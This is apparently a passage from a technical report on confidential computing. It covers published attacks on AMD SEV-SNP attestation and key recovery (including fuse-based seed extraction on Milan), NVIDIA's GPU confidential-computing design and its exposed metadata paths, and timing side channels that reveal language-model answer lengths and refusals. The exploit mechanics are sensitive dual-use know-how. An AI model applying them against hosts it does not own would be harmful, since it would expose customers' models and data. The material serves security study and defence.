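BreakFAST relies on the same behaviour but moves the address ranges of internal components, which AMD would need to lock separately. Giersfeld and colleagues also recommend that the PSP use a lower level of trust when it copies memory at the hypervisor's request. Any one of their remedies should stop the attack, but they could not test them because only AMD can change the PSP and the fabric. AMD has assigned the flaw two identifiers, CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972.

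Mior is the clearest evidence that fixing one flaw can leave related attacks possible. The paper describes it as a separate flaw from Fabricked, unrelated to AMD's fix for Fabricked. Mior also worked on firmware from before that fix. The tests again used boot firmware modified to leave routing settings unlocked, so AMD had apparently not made the PSP reject every such configuration.

Correcting the routing would be a more thorough fix, but it may not be possible on existing chips. The PSP already marks its requests as meant for main memory, and the researchers can't tell whether the mark gets lost on the way or the fabric ignores it. The fix might be a small firmware change or require a new generation of processors. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* attributes the whole group of attacks to a gap between security requirements and interconnects designed for performance.

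### Intel's signed configuration code

Intel, like AMD, treats the boot firmware as untrusted. AMD lets the motherboard's maker set many of the routing rules almost freely, then has the PSP check the result. Intel instead supplies signed code for each type of motherboard. This code runs on the main cores together with a routine similar to microcode and verifies that the firmware has configured the machine correctly.

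Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine both Intel's and AMD's designs but soon gave up on Intel's because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD has published source code for the PSP's firmware and for the routines that start the processor. Studying this code helped the researchers find Fabricked, and they urge AMD to keep publishing it.

The absence of a similar attack on TDX is only weak evidence that Intel's design is safer. Project Zero considered hostile boot firmware in a review of TDX and found no weakness, but reported that the lack of specifications and source code was an obstacle. Giersfeld and colleagues note that Intel's processors also have internal control networks, and that earlier researchers found an undocumented instruction that gives highly privileged access to them. It is not known whether a hostile host could use those networks to attack a confidential VM.

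## Security processors, attestation keys and recovery after a break

Fabricked, Mior and BreakFAST made a genuine PSP sign false reports, but the attacker had to tamper with that PSP's machine. An attacker who steals the attestation key can sign reports on any computer, without a PSP. A flaw in the component that signs reports is therefore worse, and harder to recover from, than a leak from one VM.

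### What a stolen key allows

If Skyfall leaks the insurer's disk key, it exposes only the insurer's data. Suppose the cloud company instead extracts the attestation key from a single AMD chip that it bought for the purpose. It uses the key to sign a forged report containing the measurement of the insurer's software, acceptable launch settings, a recent firmware version and the verifier's latest random number. Every check succeeds because AMD's certificate for that chip is genuine, so the insurer sends the key for its model to an unprotected server. The cloud company can use the same attestation key to deceive every other customer.

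AMD gives each chip its own key, whereas the SGX keys that Foreshadow exposed signed for a large anonymous group. AMD could therefore revoke the certificates of a single broken chip, but it would first have to identify the chip. A customer could also accept reports only from particular chips, though this is impractical if its VM may run on any of thousands of servers. Some cloud companies use their own signing key, which AMD derives for them, but this doesn't avoid the problem because the key reaches the chip over a channel protected by the chip's own attestation key.

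Besides signing reports, the PSP generates each VM's encryption key and carries out every launch and migration, according to Asad and colleagues. They describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in AMD.

### Recovery by version number

Vendors restore trust after a flaw through a process called TCB recovery. The vendor fixes the flaw and raises the firmware's version number. The chip then derives a new attestation key from the new number, and customers set their verifiers to reject reports from older versions. The key must change because an attacker who stole the old one still has it after the fix.

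AMD's first two generations of SEV had one fixed key per chip, and the firmware version was only a field in the attestation report. An attacker could reinstall old firmware, steal the key through a known vulnerability, and sign reports that listed the newest version.

Generating fresh keys after an update didn't always help either. In 2019, Google researchers reported a flaw that let a host extract a chip's private identity key, and AMD fixed the firmware. Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues (2022) later found, in *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing*, that an attacker who had stolen the old key could also obtain the new one. The PSP encrypted the keys it exported to the host by combining them with the same secret sequence every time. In a toy version, the PSP adds a fixed secret digit to a one-digit key and keeps the last digit of the sum. An attacker who has stolen the old key, 4,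 and sees its encrypted form, 9, can work out that the secret digit is 5. If the new key's encrypted form is 2, the new key must be 7, because 7 + 5 = 12.

For SEV-SNP, AMD introduced a versioned key derived from a chain of hashes. The chain starts from a random root seed that the factory stores in each chip's fuses, which can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Each further hash gives the secret for an older version.

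| Step | Calculation | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | 37² = 1,369 | 69 |
| Version 4 | 69² = 4,761 | 61 |
| Version 3 | 61² = 3,721 | 21 |
| Version 2 | 21² = 441 | 41 |
| Version 1 | 41² = 1,681 | 81 |

When the chip starts with version 3 of the firmware, it computes the chain down to 21, passes 21 to the firmware, and erases the secrets for newer versions. The firmware can hash 21 to get the secrets for versions 2 and 1. To get the secret for version 5, it would have to run the hash function backwards. That is easy in the toy version, where trial and error shows that only 11, 39, 61 and 89 have squares ending in 21, but nobody knows how to do it for the real function. Someone with the root seed, 37, can get the secret for every version by hashing it repeatedly.

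If version 3 of AMD's firmware has a vulnerability that version 5 fixes, an attacker can still reinstall version 3 and steal its signing key, but can't use that key to sign a version 5 report. An insurer that relies on these reports is safe from this attack once its verifier requires version 5.

The real seed has 256 bits, and version numbers run from 0 to 255. The chip applies the chain first to the PSP's bootloader (which loads the rest of the PSP's firmware), then to the SEV firmware, and then to the processor's microcode, so the final signing key depends on all three version numbers. AMD lets newer firmware compute older secrets so that an updated machine can still produce reports under an older version number.

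The scheme fails if verifiers keep accepting old versions. According to the practitioner blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable SGX machines still had a "trusted" attestation status in 2022, months after researchers had published the flaws.

### A published key in AMD's microcode check

In September 2024, Google researchers reported a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode updates. An AMD processor should load only microcode that AMD has signed. As usual, the signature covers a short fingerprint of the update, so anyone who can build a second update with the same fingerprint can reuse AMD's signature.

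AMD computed the fingerprint with CMAC, a function designed for two parties who share a secret key. According to Google's explanation, quoted by Openwall (2025), CMAC doesn't necessarily offer the guarantees of a cryptographic hash function. An attacker who knows the key can choose input that produces a desired result. In a simplified version, the function adds each number in the update to a running total, multiplies by the key, 7, and keeps the last two digits. A genuine update containing 12 and 30 gives 84 and then 98, so its fingerprint is 98. An attacker wants to load an update that starts with 55, which gives 85. The attacker can calculate that the next number must be 29, because (85 + 29) × 7 = 798, which gives the same fingerprint.

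Every processor has to contain the key to check updates, so AMD could not have kept it secret indefinitely. TechSpot reports that since its first Zen processors, AMD had used an example key from public documentation by NIST, the US standards institute, so nobody had to extract it.

Nspace and spq (2025) report in *EntrySign* that a flaw let them run their own microcode on all AMD processors from Zen to Zen 5 and change how instructions behave. AMD tracks the flaw as CVE-2024-56161 and rates it 7.2 (high). An attacker needs administrator rights on the host to exploit it, and could then compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a VM protected by SEV-SNP.

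AMD could recover from this flaw. It issued microcode that blocks forged updates and, on some platforms, new SEV firmware that lets verifiers reject unpatched machines.

### MilanLaunchy and BadFuse

Recovery failed on Milan, AMD's third EPYC generation and the first with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes how to extract the root seed from these chips using software alone. The attack requires control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the server board. They tested it on EPYC 7413 processors in a TYAN board, replacing the firmware through the board's baseboard management controller (BMC) without opening the server.

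The first of their two attacks, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the PSP. It builds on CVE-2021-26315, a flaw that AMD disclosed in November 2021 without technical details. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-26315* (2021), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as insufficient verification of data authenticity.

AMD distributed some of the PSP's firmware in encrypted form, and on Milan its signature covers the encrypted version. An attacker who replaces the decryption key can therefore change the code the PSP runs, and the signature stays valid because the encrypted firmware hasn't changed. AMD protected the key against replacement with a secret that is the same in every Milan chip, so an attacker who extracts it from one chip can use it on all of them.

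A replacement key normally turns the firmware into meaningless data. But the attacker only has to control the first instruction, which is 32 bits long, and can find a suitable key by trying about 2³² (roughly 4 billion) keys, which takes a few minutes on average. Shen and Qin chose a key that made the first instruction a jump to their own code. The server then started normally, and its operating system could read whatever their code had taken from the PSP.

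AMD's 2021 fix held up against this attack on its own. AMD had stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number. An attacker can still reinstall the old firmware, but the chip then derives only the secret for the lowest version. In the toy chain, the attacker gets 81 and can't compute the others.

The second attack, BadFuse, removes this limit by recovering the root seed from the fuses. After startup, the chip blocks all reading of these fuses until it is switched off and on again, but it doesn't block writing. The attacker sets one fuse to 1, restarts the machine and checks whether the derived secret has changed. If it has, the fuse was previously 0; otherwise, it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the whole seed.

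The procedure leaves every fuse at 1, so the chip can no longer derive its original keys. But the attacker has a record of the original seed, which AMD's certificates match. AMD had designed an error check for this part of the fuses that would have made the attack much harder, but had not switched it on.

Shen and Qin found a second way to obtain the seed. An undocumented feature lets the chip check firmware against a public key other than AMD's. An attacker who writes their own key into the fuses can sign firmware with version number 255, the highest possible. The secret for that version is equivalent to the root seed.

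An earlier team had extracted the same seeds in 2021 by disturbing the chip's voltage supply, but that required physical access.

### Why an update cannot repair Milan

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. On 12 May, AMD published *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), which calls it a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware. This is true while a server runs modern firmware, but a hostile cloud company can go back to the old version.

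The researchers reported BadFuse to AMD on 8 April. AMD replied three weeks later that an internal expert saw no need for action, because the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability already disclosed. BadFuse does depend on MilanLaunchy, but AMD overlooked that it gives the attacker the root seed. The 2021 fix worked only because the hash chain confined an attacker to the lowest version's secret, and the root seed removes that limit.

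AMD can't fix the chip's first startup code, which is built permanently into the hardware, and Milan has no mechanism to block old bootloaders. AMD also can't replace a chip's seed or take back one that an attacker has copied. Raising the version number doesn't help, because an attacker with the root seed can derive valid keys for every version, including those AMD hasn't released yet.

Attestation reports from an honest operator's Milan servers are still genuine, but the insurer cannot tell them from forgeries. If the insurer distrusts the cloud company, it should reject Milan chips and pay for a newer generation.

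AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check a fingerprint of the decrypted firmware, so MilanLaunchy doesn't work on them, and an attacker would need another way to run code on the PSP before trying BadFuse. Shen and Qin tried BadFuse only on Milan, so it is unknown whether the newer chips leave the seed's fuses writable.

Until recently, attackers with physical access had one such way. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) acknowledges another report by Shen, of a flaw that affected server chips from Milan to Zen 5. AMD issued fixes even though physical attacks are outside its threat model. For Milan, it did not raise the bootloader's version number, but it lists a separate status bit that marks the fix. Unless another version number also rose, a Milan machine signs with the same key before and after the update.

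According to Unmitigated Risk's timeline, a researcher extracted an SGX root key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors in March 2026. Intel can't replace that key with an update either, because it is also stored in fuses.

### What Google's review found

Before these attacks, Google's security teams had spent several months reviewing the Milan version of the PSP, with AMD's cooperation and access to its source code. Forshaw (2022) counts 19 issues, all of which AMD fixed.

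One bug was that the PSP did not clear a 20-kilobyte working area between commands. A second bug let leftover data affect a checksum that the host received. The researchers used this to guess a VM's memory one byte at a time, much as the Heracles team did later, and also recovered parts of the chip's identity keys.

In another test, the team plugged in a programmable device to imitate a malicious expansion card. The PSP accepted the device's memory in place of main memory. The device could then return altered information about a VM and switch on debug mode. AMD's fix made the PSP check that the memory routing was locked and that the addresses led to main memory.

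Fabricked and Mior later exploited very similar weaknesses. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes Fabricked to a missing lock check in the PSP firmware on some Zen 5 products. The earlier fix therefore either missed some cases or was absent from the newer chips.

The review also came close to finding CacheWarp. Cohen and colleagues tested whether the INVD instruction could discard a VM's recent changes, and found that the changes survived. They concluded that INVD probably didn't discard changes when SEV-SNP was on. But the test apparently ran with AMD's safe replacement for INVD in place, which a CacheWarp attacker switches off.

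The team still concluded that the firmware "meets a high security bar". For example, the PSP handles one command at a time, so an attacker could not exploit a memory error in its signature check. The review excluded physical attacks and the leaks from repeated ciphertext. Google sells confidential VMs on AMD processors, so it had an interest in a favourable verdict, though it published its successful attacks in detail. Lagar-Cavilla and Cohen say in *Security through collaboration* that Google Cloud had installed all the fixes by the time the review appeared.

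### Proofs about the interface

A review can find bugs but can't show that none are left. Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, tried to prove security mathematically. They translated AMD's specification into a model of the commands and messages that the PSP, the VM, its owner and the host exchange. Then they used Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of steps that violates a given property. If the search finishes without finding one, this proves that the property holds for every sequence the model allows, however long.

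The researchers analysed nearly 100 properties, such as whether a key stays secret or whether a host can pass off an old message as new. Most of the critical ones held, which is good evidence that a host can't defeat SEV-SNP just by sending permitted commands in an unexpected order.

The exceptions arose because messages between a VM and the PSP are not tied to a particular machine. This weakness is hard to remove because AMD wanted VMs to move between servers without interruption. In the model, it partly compromises the integrity of attestation reports. AMD's specification is also vague about the migration agent, a helper VM that decides where other VMs may move. A cloud provider could exploit this to convince a third party that a VM runs on up-to-date firmware when it doesn't. Paradžik and colleagues could not try these attacks on real hardware because open-source tools did not yet fully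 support moving a running VM.

The model leaves out memory encryption, the structure of the Reverse Map Table and the chip's fuses, and it assumes perfect cryptography. It therefore can't show that AMD chose the wrong function for its microcode fingerprints or that software can write to the fuses. It also describes AMD's specification, whereas most of the attacks on SEV-SNP exploit the way AMD built the chip.

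### How long patches take

AMD publishes the date it sends a fix to server makers, and usually announces the flaw later. It does not report when cloud companies install the resulting BIOS updates and restart their servers.

Google reported the microcode flaw on 25 September 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025). AMD sent out the first server updates 11 weeks later, and the flaw became public seven weeks after that. Administrators can often load new microcode while a server is running, but servers with an older BIOS can't load this fix or any later microcode that way. They need a BIOS update and a restart first.

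| Flaw | Fix for server makers | Public notice |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode signature check, Zen 1 to Zen 4 servers | 13 to 16 December 2024 | 3 February 2025 |
| The same flaw, Zen 5 servers | Planned for April 2025 | 7 April 2025 |
| CVE-2025-29950, first-generation EPYC servers | 31 July 2025 | February 2026 |
| Code execution on the PSP with physical access, Milan to Zen 5 servers | 10 November to 15 December 2025 | 11 August 2026 |

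Thomas-Krenn's *Security advisories on AMD-SB-3023*, a server seller's overview, gives the July date for CVE-2025-29950, and AMD (2026) gives the date of the notice. Fixes for embedded chips often take longer to arrive. For the last flaw in the table, AMD released the final embedded update on 13 April 2026, five months after the first server fix.

As with Fabricked, a hostile cloud company may learn of a flaw months before the insurer does. Once the notice is out, the insurer has to decide when to raise its verifier's minimum version. If it raises it immediately, it can't start its VM on any server that the cloud company hasn't yet updated. If it waits, its verifier keeps accepting machines with a publicly known flaw.

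## How NVIDIA's confidential computing mode works and what researchers found

The insurer can set its verifier to require a recent processor with patched firmware, but its language model runs mostly on the GPU. A server's administrators can normally read and change a GPU's settings and memory. NVIDIA built GPU-CC to prevent this and introduced it with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

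NVIDIA has published overviews and patents, but it keeps most of the firmware and much of the software closed, so researchers from IBM and Ohio State University had to reconstruct the design. In their MLSys paper *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) compared the patents with the behaviour of a test server. The server had two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100 GPUs, one of which they assigned to a confidential VM. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers inside the VM to record what passed between the VM and the GPU. They also inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile cloud provider could.

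### Why the GPU depends on the processor's TEE

GPU-CC works only with a confidential VM. This VM decrypts the model, runs the driver that configures the GPU, and holds the keys for traffic between itself and the GPU. A host that breaks into the VM, for example with StackWarp or WeSee, can therefore copy the model before it reaches the GPU and send the GPU commands as if it were the VM. Gu and colleagues add that known attacks on GPU hardware typically assume the attacker already has direct access to the GPU, which breaking into the VM would provide.

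*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists SEV as the minimum requirement on AMD servers and recommends SEV-SNP. Plain SEV was designed on the assumption that the operator is well-meaning, so an insurer that distrusts the cloud company should treat SEV-SNP as mandatory.

The GPU's software also enlarges the TCB. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), a proposal for keeping different users' data apart on a GPU, counts 1.4 million lines of code in the driver for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs. The pared-down Linux kernel in the same VM has 1 million lines. The VM also needs the CUDA runtime, whose size the paper lists as unknown.

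### From reset to shared keys

The host turns on GPU-CC with a command sent either through the BMC or over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. The change takes effect when the GPU resets. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that the GPU locks its memory during the reset until firmware has erased it, so nobody can recover an earlier customer's data. The firmware then sets up a firewall against the host.

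The GPU contains several small control processors, separate from the cores that do the arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. A third, SEC2, checks signed commands and erases memory. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 also signs the attestation reports, but according to a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference, the FSP does. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is correct because the firmware is closed. They consider the difference unimportant for security because the customer has to trust both processors anyway.

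The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which places it in memory that the host can alter. The FSP copies the first part into the GPU and checks NVIDIA's signature on it, and that part then copies and checks the rest. Because each check applies to the GPU's own copy, the host can't swap the firmware afterwards. Tampering with it earlier only stops the GPU from starting.

The driver and the GSP then use Diffie-Hellman key exchange to agree on a secret without sending it. In an example with small numbers, both sides know the public numbers 3 and 17. The driver chooses the secret number 6, raises 3 to that power and divides by 17, which leaves a remainder of 15. The GSP chooses 7 and gets 11 in the same way. They exchange these remainders over PCIe. The driver then raises 11 to the power of 6, and the GSP raises 15 to the power of 7. When they divide the results by 17, both get a remainder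 of 8, which is the shared secret. The host can see 15 and 11, but with numbers of realistic size it could not work out the secret from them.

The two sides derive 44 keys from the shared secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and 32 belong to the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. Each of the eight copy engines has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the kernel.

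### The firewall and the register scan

A host normally controls a GPU through ranges of memory addresses. One range maps to the GPU's control registers, which contain settings and status values, and another maps to its memory. In GPU-CC mode, the firewall blocks the host from the protected part of the memory, which is most of it, and hides most of the control registers.

NVIDIA has not published a list of the registers that stay visible, so Gu and colleagues counted them. Their program read the whole 16-megabyte register window of an H100 4 bytes at a time, first in normal mode and then in GPU-CC mode, making about 4.2 million reads in each.

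| Result of the read | Normal mode | GPU-CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the firewall hides nearly everything a host could otherwise read, but the scan did not test what a host can write. A zero can also mean either that the firewall is hiding a register or that no register exists at that address. NVIDIA says some registers have to stay accessible for managing the GPU, but without documentation nobody outside the company can tell whether all 1,042 fields are harmless. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what they do.

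The scan covered only the PCIe connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the GPU also restricts the BMC to anonymous information about the card's health, disables a hardware debugging port, and switches off performance counters, which CounterSEVeillance used to extract secrets on AMD's processors. NVIDIA is the only source for these three claims.

### GPU attestation

Before the insurer's VM sends anything secret to the GPU, it must check that the GPU is genuine and runs the expected firmware. Each H100 has a unique identity key in its fuses, and NVIDIA says it destroys all other copies during manufacturing. At every full reset, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The identity key then signs a certificate for that attestation key.

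A verifier inside the VM collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. As with AMD's chips, it relies on its own copy of the root certificate and checks for revoked certificates. It then requests a report of 64 records containing fingerprints of the firmware and settings, and compares these with the expected fingerprints, which it downloads from NVIDIA. If everything matches, the customer marks the GPU as ready. The driver doesn't accept work until then.

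NVIDIA also runs a remote service that can do these checks. According to Nertney, the service stores the random number from each request for 24 hours and rejects requests that reuse it.

The ready mark does not prove that anyone has done the checks, because in a mode for developers the GPU sets the mark by itself. This mode also leaves the performance counters readable. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), attestation fails in this mode, so a customer who runs attestation will notice.

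The insurer can check the VM's attestation more independently than the GPU's. It can calculate the VM's measurement from its own copy of the software, but it has to get the GPU's expected fingerprints from NVIDIA because it can't inspect the firmware. The local verifier runs inside the confidential VM, so a host that has forged the VM's attestation, as in Fabricked, can replace the verifier with a program that approves any GPU. TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment on the memory bus, also undermines GPU attestation through the processor.

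### Encrypted transfer through a staging buffer

The GPU can't read the confidential VM's private memory, and the VM can't reach the GPU's protected memory through the firewall. They exchange data through what NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all access.

To load the insurer's model, software in the VM encrypts it one piece at a time and writes each encrypted piece to the staging buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the piece, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into protected memory. The GPU's results return to the VM by the reverse process. A GPU program that works on protected memory can't write to unprotected memory, so a faulty or malicious program can't leak decrypted records by writing them there.

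The encryption includes a counter that both sides advance after every message. The host therefore sees different ciphertext even when two messages are identical, whereas AMD's memory encryption can produce repeated ciphertext. The counter also prevents replays. If the host saves the seventh message and sends it again in place of the eighth, the GPU checks it against its own counter, which is now at 8, and rejects it.

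This detour slows transfers but not calculations. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured both on a B300, a GPU from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. Matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed, while transfers to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Text generation throughput fell by 13 to 27%, compared with the 4 to 8% that Chrapek and colleagues measured on an H100. A faster GPU finishes its calculations sooner, so transfers take up a larger share of the time.

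Software can recover much of the lost speed. Loading a model with 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds with the standard program and 8.4 seconds with one that opened several encrypted channels at once. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Six paths between the VM and the GPU

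NVIDIA added encryption to software that it had written for a trusted host. Gu and colleagues identified six separate paths that the driver uses to send data, each with its own format and protection.

| Path | Purpose | What GPU-CC protects | What remains exposed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Managing the GPU | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and the number of parts in a message |
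| Memory transfers through the GSP | Reads and writes by the driver | The data | Timing that differs with the size of a transfer |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | The reports | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | Automatic movement of data between VM and GPU | The data and most of the control information | Queue pointers and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
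| Memory erasure | Clearing GPU memory after use | Commands, against alteration | The text of the commands, and the completion signals |
| CUDA | Model weights, customer data and GPU programs | Encryption takes place, but its full extent is unknown | Whether every part has protection |

On the first path, the driver encrypts each command but leaves its header readable. The shared memory also contains a table of the addresses of all the queues. The first entry is the table's own address, so a host can easily recognise the table. Gu and colleagues found the table and the headers in a copy of the memory taken from the hypervisor. They report that a message with several parts often reveals the type of command it contains.

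The second path encrypts the data but may reveal its size. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of a VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer, so a host that watched the command queue might distinguish large transfers from small ones. Memory faults leak even less, because they are rare and the host learns only that one has occurred.

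Unified virtual memory, which automatically moves data to wherever the program needs it next, has the most elaborate protection. The driver first sends signed commands to SEC2, which sets up 16 pairs of encrypted channels that the driver then uses for the actual work. SEC2's own queue stays unencrypted in shared memory. An attacker might redirect SEC2 to other commands, but SEC2 would reject any without a valid signature.

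The path for erasing memory has a similar gap. SEC2 can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so it sends an unencrypted signal when it finishes a job. A host could forge this signal, and the driver might then treat memory as erased before SEC2 has finished, though Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate this. Newer drivers contain an additional, as yet unused encryption key for this path, and the researchers suspect that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the commands later.

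The insurer's model and health records travel on the sixth path, CUDA, which the researchers could examine least. They saw the closed software fetch the right keys and call standard encryption functions, but could not tell whether it encrypts everything that needs protection, such as the arguments passed to each GPU program or the settings for launching it. They describe how a secure design would handle these items, but call this speculation.

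### Confirmed leaks and possible manipulation

Gu and colleagues confirmed that a host can read information about the commands the driver sends to the GPU, including when it sends them and how far the GPU has got in processing them. They did not use this information to learn anything about a particular model or patient. Model weights, customer data and encryption keys did not leak in any of their experiments.

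Gu and colleagues infer from the design that manipulation is possible. A host can change the unprotected queue positions, which might make the GPU skip a command, repeat it or run commands in the wrong order. This could disturb the insurer's calculations, but the host can't write its own commands without the keys. They report no working attack of this kind. In their conference slides, they conclude that GPU-CC secures bulk data but not always the context around it.

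Exploiting any of these weaknesses requires control of the host. Someone who can only send requests to the insurer's model over the network cannot access the staging buffers or the registers.

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper doesn't mention a reply or a fix. They recommend that NVIDIA also encrypt the headers and queue information, and make memory transfer commands take the same amount of time regardless of size.

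### What changed from Hopper to Blackwell

NVIDIA advertises stronger protection in the Blackwell generation, but some of it arrived later than the announcements suggest, and outsiders have confirmed only part of it.

| Feature | Hopper | Blackwell | Basis for the Blackwell claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Access control, no encryption | Encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000; probably access control only on the B300 | NVIDIA alone for the RTX PRO 6000; Yin and Wang for the B300 |
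| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | NVIDIA alone |
| GPUs per confidential VM | One, or all eight in a server | One in August 2025; one, two, four or eight by May 2026 | NVIDIA, then Yin and Wang |
| Direct encrypted access to the VM's memory | Not available | Announced, but not in the software that researchers tested | NVIDIA; Gu and colleagues |

Sources disagree about whether the GPU encrypts its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes data in GPU memory as encrypted. Yin and Wang, relying on Gu and colleagues' analysis of the H100, write that the GPU only controls access to its memory. They also point to the B300's nearly unchanged speed in confidential computing mode, but this is weak evidence because hardware can encrypt memory quickly and their memory test did slow down by about 9%. NVIDIA's release notes mention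 memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are separate from the GPU. Until NVIDIA documents memory encryption for its other models, the insurer should not count on it.

The lack of memory encryption matters less on the H100 and B300 than it would on a CPU, because their memory is inside the same package as the GPU. An attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny connections, which would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes such sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model but includes basic ones, such as using a device to read traffic on the PCIe connection.

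Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. On Hopper, NVIDIA left this connection unencrypted. A confidential VM that needs more than one GPU gets all eight in the server and the switches that connect them, so no other tenant shares the links. Somebody who taps the links on the board could still read the data.

Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic and that a confidential VM can use up to eight of them. But according to the release notes from the same month, Blackwell was still limited to one GPU per confidential VM, which NVIDIA called a temporary limit, and could not yet replace its encryption keys during operation. NVIDIA warns about the same key limitation in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where an attacker with administrator rights could keep collecting encrypted data and try to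 break the key.

By May 2026, Yin and Wang could run confidential VMs with two B300 GPUs, which exchanged 510 gigabytes per second over NVLink. This shows that the mode works, but not that the traffic is encrypted. They also point out that attestation lets a customer check each GPU, but not yet the software that configures the NVLink switches or the routes it has set. The host runs that software and so decides which GPUs can reach each other. If NVLink encryption works as NVIDIA describes, a wrong route should expose only ciphertext. Independent testing of the encryption is therefore more important while customers can't verify the routes.

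Direct encrypted access would remove the staging buffer. The processor and the GPU would authenticate each other, the PCIe hardware would encrypt their traffic, and the GPU could then read the VM's private memory directly. Both chips and any PCIe switch between them must support this. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper describes it as an option for Blackwell in one place and as a future feature in another. Gu and colleagues found that a later driver release still supported only staging buffers on both generations. Linux gained its first support for the underlying link encryption in February 2026.

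This change would close several gaps in the six paths, because the driver would no longer have to decide separately what to encrypt for each one. But it would require more trust in the GPU. A compromised GPU can read only what the VM sends it when transfers go through a staging buffer, whereas direct access would let it read or change the VM's private memory. A flaw in the GPU's firmware could then expose data that the insurer never meant to process on the GPU.

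### Side channels in language-model inference

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and repeats a similar series of memory accesses for each. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, warns that an attacker might observe this pattern even when the model runs in a TEE. According to the survey, nobody had yet studied such leaks systematically for language models in TEEs, and the published experiments come from ordinary GPU servers.

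*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tenant can learn about a model on a different GPU in the same server. Both GPUs exchange data with the server's main memory through the same memory controller. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own buffer in that memory and times each read. When the other GPU writes to many different pages, these reads slow down, by about 80 nanoseconds in one test. The slowdown lasts as long as the model is generating its answer.

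The researchers used this duration to estimate the length of each answer. The estimated and actual lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean the estimates put the answers in perfect order. The researchers could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with an accuracy of up to 95.5% averaged over refusals and normal answers, but only for models whose refusals are shorter than their other answers. The attacker needs no administrator rights and never contacts the model.

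The attack failed on about a third of newly started victim programs because the attacker could not tell where one answer ended and the next began. It also needs a model that writes to main memory continuously, and a common production setup with short bursts of traffic did not leak measurably.

The tests separated tenants by process, container or user account, not by confidential VMs. Encryption alone would not stop the attack, because the signal depends on how many pages the victim uses, not what they contain. But a GPU in confidential mode sends its data through staging buffers, and if these reuse a small area of memory, the signal might disappear. Researchers would have to test this on servers that run several confidential VMs with one GPU each, an arrangement NVIDIA has supported on Hopper since August 2025.

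*PAGE404* (2026) examines an attack between tenants who share a single GPU in NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, a chip that combines a CPU and a GPU. The chip automatically moves pages between CPU and GPU memory, and the resulting delays let one tenant estimate how many tokens another tenant's model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. NVIDIA acknowledged the researchers' report. This attack is less relevant to the insurer because the GPU-CC modes described here assign each GPU to a single VM.

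A hostile host that only wants to know the length of an answer gains little from either technique, because it already carries the VM's network traffic and can see how much data leaves. Other tenants can't see that traffic, so the leak gives them new information. Song and colleagues nearly eliminated the leak by placing tenants on separate memory controllers, but the cloud company decides which customers share a controller.

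## Flaws in GPU firmware, GPU memory and server management controllers

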